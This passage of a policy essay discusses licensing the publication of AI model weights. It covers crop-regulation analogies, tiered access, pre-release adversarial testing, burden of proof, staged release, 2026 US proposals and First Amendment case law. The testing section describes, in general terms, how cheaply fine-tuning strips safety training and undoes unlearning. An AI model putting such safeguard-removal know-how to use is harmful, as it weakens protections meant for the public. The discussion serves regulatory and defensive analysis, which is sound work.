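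European farmers usually buy new maize seed every year and the plant does not survive in the wild there, so a modified variety would disappear within a season or two if the company stopped selling it. Oilseed rape is harder to remove because spilled seed can lie in the soil and sprout years later. When the European Commission ended permission for several modified varieties in 2007, it allowed traces of up to 0.9 percent in food and feed for five years, and later extended the period.

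Model weights are more like the oilseed rape than the maize. If a permit to publish weights expired after two years, people with copies would keep them. But the developer would have to stop offering the download, and commercial hosts would have to drop the model if the law let them run only models with a current permit. The regulator would not need to prove anything first, so an expiring permit would make withdrawal easier but would not help with recall.

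### Who applies, and for which copies

The natural applicant for a release permit is the company that wants to publish the weights. New Zealand requires a new approval for each different genetic modification. An AI regulator could not require one for each altered model, because people upload them by the thousand. One application would have to cover the altered copies that other people are likely to make.

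Developers could also choose to publish in the country with the weakest rules, since a file published in one country is available in all of them. New Zealand's *Gene Technology Bill* (2024) would let its regulator agree on joint risk assessments with regulators overseas, mainly to save effort. For model weights, joint assessments would also help make refusals effective, because a developer refused in one country could otherwise publish the same file in another.

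Most models should never need a permit. Toh and Jain propose three tiers of access, based on a system's capability, autonomy, field of use, purpose and safety record. A model goes in the highest tier that any of these factors indicates. Models used for teaching would be as open as possible, and the public could not download models in the top tier. Independent bodies would run the system so that developers do not classify their own products. The top tier amounts to a permanent ban on publishing the most capable models, which goes further than a permit. The capabilities of today's top models appear in smaller ones within a year or two, so the regulator would also have to keep moving the boundaries between tiers.

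### Testing the copies that other people will make

A regulator that tests only the version the developer submits will miss much of the danger. Toh and Jain cite research that used less than $200 of computing to undo the safety training of a Llama 2 model with 70 billion weights. For safety purposes, the altered model is a different model, and nobody has to test it before using it.

Tse and colleagues want developers to attack their own models before release. Testers would retrain the model on harmful material, edit its weights and change its internal signals while it runs, to find the most dangerous version that somebody could make. They need full access to the weights to do this. Testing only what an ordinary user could do is not enough, because a professional team can remove the safeguards once and publish the result for everyone else. Removing the safeguards also increases dangerous ability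 more in larger models.

Refusal training should count for little in a permit application. Attackers have needed as few as ten unrelated training examples to undo some methods meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. Tse and colleagues have more confidence in leaving hazardous material out of the training data, because attackers can't recover knowledge the model never learned. A user can still paste the missing information into a prompt.

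The result also depends on which attacker the testers assume. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, suggests describing attackers by their technical skill, knowledge of the field, organization, equipment, money and time. Developers would set these assumptions before testing, as medical researchers register their plans before a trial, so that a developer that disliked its results could not later dismiss the attacker as unrealistic. For published weights, the assumptions also have to allow for several years of falling costs.

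### Who has to prove what

Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". The same month, Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that its Claude Opus 4.6 could help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction.

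If testers try 3,000 times to get dangerous help from a model and fail every time, they can be 95 percent confident that the true success rate is below about 0.1 percent (three divided by the number of attempts). If 100,000 people later make similar attempts, as many as 100 could still succeed. This calculation assumes that the testers' methods are as good as the attackers', which is optimistic when the attackers have years to work.

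A workable rule would divide the burden of proof between the developer and the regulator. The developer would have to show that it had run the required tests, on retrained copies as well as the original, and that the results fell below set limits. The regulator could still refuse a permit, but it would have to produce its own evidence. If developers had to prove that a model was safe, a regulator could hardly ever approve a very capable one, and if the regulator had to prove that a model was dangerous, developers would gain from weak testing.

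Tse and colleagues suggest matching the amount of evidence to what the release would add. A model more capable than the best hosted ones would get an outside audit and the most intensive testing, while one well behind them would need only a simplified evaluation. However, similar scores on one test do not prove that a release adds nothing, as an example from Zhang shows. When OpenAI studied the risk of attackers tampering with its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best hosted model on questions about practical know-how for biological work. Other leading open-weight models scored about the same, yet according to Zhang's summary, OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss could add new capabilities relevant to biological risk.

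### Hosting first and releasing in stages

A permit could require a developer to host its model for some time before publishing the weights, which is worthwhile when a dangerous fault might show up in that time. Moonshot hosted Kimi K3 for only 11 days first. If a danger takes a year on average to come to light, as assumed earlier, a 45-day period would reveal about 12 percent of dangers. A wait long enough to reveal half would be longer than the time by which open models now trail hosted ones, so another developer would probably have published an equally capable model by then. A regulator would learn more in a short period by giving testers the weights than by waiting for customers to run into problems.

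Tse and colleagues report that Z.AI, which co-wrote their framework, cited possible misuse of its GLM-5.3 model in August 2026 and released it in stages. Z.AI first let selected security partners test the model in controlled settings, then opened hosted access more widely, and published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. Under the framework, developers may publish green-zone models in full, should restrict or stage the release of yellow-zone models, and should suspend the release of red-zone models.

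The order of the stages matters more than their number, because some stages are harder to reverse than others. A developer can end hosted access for everyone at any time, but sending the weights to approved researchers may be irreversible, as it was with Meta's LLaMA. In any stage it wants to be able to reverse, the developer should therefore keep the weights on its own servers, or encrypted on customers' machines.

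### American proposals in 2026

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would let the federal government block the release of certain models it judges unsafe, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which draws on a September Reuters story. Developers would also have a duty of care, requiring them to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. A company could challenge a decision in federal court. At the time of the report, the senators were still arguing over who would run the safety tests and had published no text.

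The senators' draft is aimed at the most capable models. In the United States, according to Reuters, these belong to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which all mainly sell hosted models. If the final bill defines the category by comparison with the best models available, it might not cover an open-weight model that is a few months behind, even though that model's release would be harder to undo than a hosted model's.

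Another bill from 2026 provides for 45 days of access to a model before release. That could give testers time to retrain the model and look for its worst abilities, but access alone does not let anyone stop the release.

Anthropic's own draft bill would make it much harder for the government to block a model. Politico published the confidential text on October 16, after the company circulated it in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported that the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not need a license. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws, and the company said it would rewrite that wording because it was "not precise enough".

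The imminence test suits hosted models better than published ones. If a court refuses to block a hosted model and the danger becomes clearer a month later, the government can return with better evidence and the developer can still switch the model off. Once weights are published, a later order cannot recall all the copies, so the government has to win its case before publication. But the harm may be years away, occurring only after the model has become cheap to run or someone has worked out how to misuse it. The government could have good evidence that publication would eventually be disastrous and still lose because the disaster was not imminent.

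In August, the White House adopted a voluntary framework under which companies can submit hosted models for the government to review before release on agreed security terms. The administration did not plan to publish the document, but Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reported that it explicitly disclaims any restriction on open models after release. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", Alibaba's family of models. Kyle Chan of Brookings thought the administration seemed more afraid of a few companies dominating hosted AI than of Chinese competition. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the arrangement a de facto licensing system and noted that outsiders still could not tell which models it covered.

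As of early December 2026, Congress had not enacted any of these proposals.

### Whether publishing weights is speech

In the United States, a law requiring a permit before publication would face a free speech challenge under the First Amendment. Courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which are bans on speech before it happens. The *Progressive* case of 1979 might have clarified how far the First Amendment protects dangerous technical information, but the government dropped it.

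The main precedent on software began with Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley who wrote an encryption program called Snuffle in the 1990s. The State Department refused him permission to publish it. A federal appeals panel sided with Bernstein in 1999 because programmers use source code, the readable form of a program, to explain ideas to one another. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government settled before the rehearing. Two other appeals courts have since agreed that source code can be speech, but one of them upheld an order against distributing a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs because the order targeted what the program did.

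Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights fall outside even this protection because nobody writes them or reads them to learn an idea. They are billions of numbers that a machine uses to calculate, which makes them more like the finished program than its source code. He borrows the law professor Orin Kerr's example that handing someone a padlock is an excellent way to explain how it works, but that does not make padlocks speech. Mark and Scher agree that weights are probably unprotected, but they think that training algorithms probably are protected.

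Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, takes the opposite view. He argues that weights are data rather than instructions, and that they encode a huge body of human writing that the developer selected. The Supreme Court said in 2024 that selecting and arranging other people's speech is itself expression, even when algorithms do the sorting. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer differently from one trained on MSNBC's. Paradis does not think it matters that people cannot read weights, because nobody can read the pits on a CD either. If he is right, a licensing law would have to serve a compelling purpose and restrict no more than necessary. He adds that laws concerning national security have sometimes passed this test.

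The CD comparison is the weakest part of his argument. A player turns the pits back into the song somebody recorded, while a model produces text that its developer never wrote or chose. Salib (2024) makes a similar point, comparing a developer to a parent, whose child's speech is not the parent's own. But Salib accepts that the First Amendment still applies, though less strictly, when the government burdens speech by regulating the tools people use to speak.

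Users' rights may be harder for the government to get around. Rozenshtein concedes that restricting weights could violate those rights if it stopped people from using a model, but he thinks most people can use a hosted one. That argument has been weaker since June 2026, when the Commerce Department's order cut everyone off from Claude Fable 5. Americans also have some right to receive foreign ideas. In 1965 the Supreme Court protected the right to receive Communist propaganda by mail, and a ban on downloading Chinese models might raise a similar objection.

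A more recent case helps the government, though perhaps not much. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose its place on American platforms. The Nation (2025) called the decision very good news for AI regulation. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *The US Supreme Court's TikTok Ruling Is a Scandal* criticized the justices for not examining the government's security claims closely enough. The Court relied largely on the danger that TikTok would send Americans' data to China. A copy of K3 running on an American company's own servers need not send anything to Moonshot, so the government would need a different reason. Thorlin's *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (September 2026) concluded that the Court's recent rulings leave only a narrow path for federal regulation of open-weight models.

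### Writing a license that could survive in court

No court has settled whether weights are speech, so a careful legislature would assume they might be. For this reason, Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system. Mark and Scher think a permit system with the right procedures would probably survive a First Amendment challenge even if weights were protected speech. The Supreme Court set out the basic procedures in a 1965 film censorship case, which required the censor to decide quickly, go to court to uphold a refusal, and carry the burden of proof there.

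American free-speech law may therefore put the burden of proof on the government, while the limits of testing are a reason to put it on the developer. A statute could partly reconcile these positions by defining in advance what counts as proof. If retrained copies of a model scored above a stated level on a test of help with biological weapons, that result alone could justify refusing a permit. The government would still have the burden of proof but could meet it with test results the developer had been required to supply.

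The grounds for refusing a permit matter just as much. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that the government may restrict the transfer of weights because of the dangerous things they enable, rather than any message they express. That argument would cover a permit that depended on a model's hacking ability, but plainly not China's registration system, which checks whether a chatbot's answers are politically acceptable.

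### What can continue after release

A developer can still have duties after it publishes a model's weights, and a regulator can enforce some of them because they fall on companies it can find.

| Duty | Who would carry it out | Where a regulator could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting serious incidents | Developers and hosts | Against companies in its jurisdiction, for incidents they know about |
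| Tracking derivatives | Developers supply a detection method, and download platforms use it | Against both, but not for copies kept on private machines |
| Helping defenders | Developers | Before release, or later if the company still has money and staff |
| Keeping safeguards on | Hosts | Against hosts in its jurisdiction, but hardly ever against private users |
| Meeting conditions for the next model | Developers | Against any developer that needs another permit |

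Incident reporting is the easiest duty to write into law, since California and New York already require it of large developers. It works less well for published weights, because the developer sees only what happens on its own servers. Tse and colleagues suggest using indirect evidence. Attempts to misuse a hosted model give some idea of what people are doing with downloaded copies of similar models, and researchers can examine the altered versions on public sites. A regulator could also require reports from cloud companies and victims of attacks, who may know more than the developer.

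To help trace derivatives, the regulator could follow the European rule on crops and require each applicant to supply a way to detect its model in altered form. Developers can do this before release, so the regulator can withhold the permit until they do. Download platforms would be responsible for finding copies after release. This search is needed because people often upload altered versions without the original model's restrictions on use.

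Developers could help defenders by giving hospitals, software companies and security agencies early access to a model, and by publishing fixes for faults found later. This duty is easy to neglect once the publicity has passed. A regulator could require developers to fund the work in advance, as the NRC does for decommissioning nuclear plants, so that it can continue if the company closes or loses interest.

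The regulator has the most leverage when it can refuse a developer's next release permit for neglecting duties on an earlier model. Suppose tracking derivatives properly costs a developer $2 million a year, and permission to publish its next model is worth $50 million. If neglecting the work brings a 10 percent chance that the regulator will notice and refuse the next permit, the expected loss is $5 million, so doing the work is cheaper. If the next permit is worth only $10 million, the expected loss is $1 million and the developer saves money by neglecting the duty, unless the regulator inspects more often or adds a fine.

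A regulator can't use this threat against a developer that won't publish another model or doesn't need the regulator's permission. Moonshot, for example, does not need an American permit to publish weights from Beijing. China's planned export rules may let Chinese officials set conditions on Kimi K3's successor, and other governments would then have to negotiate with those officials.
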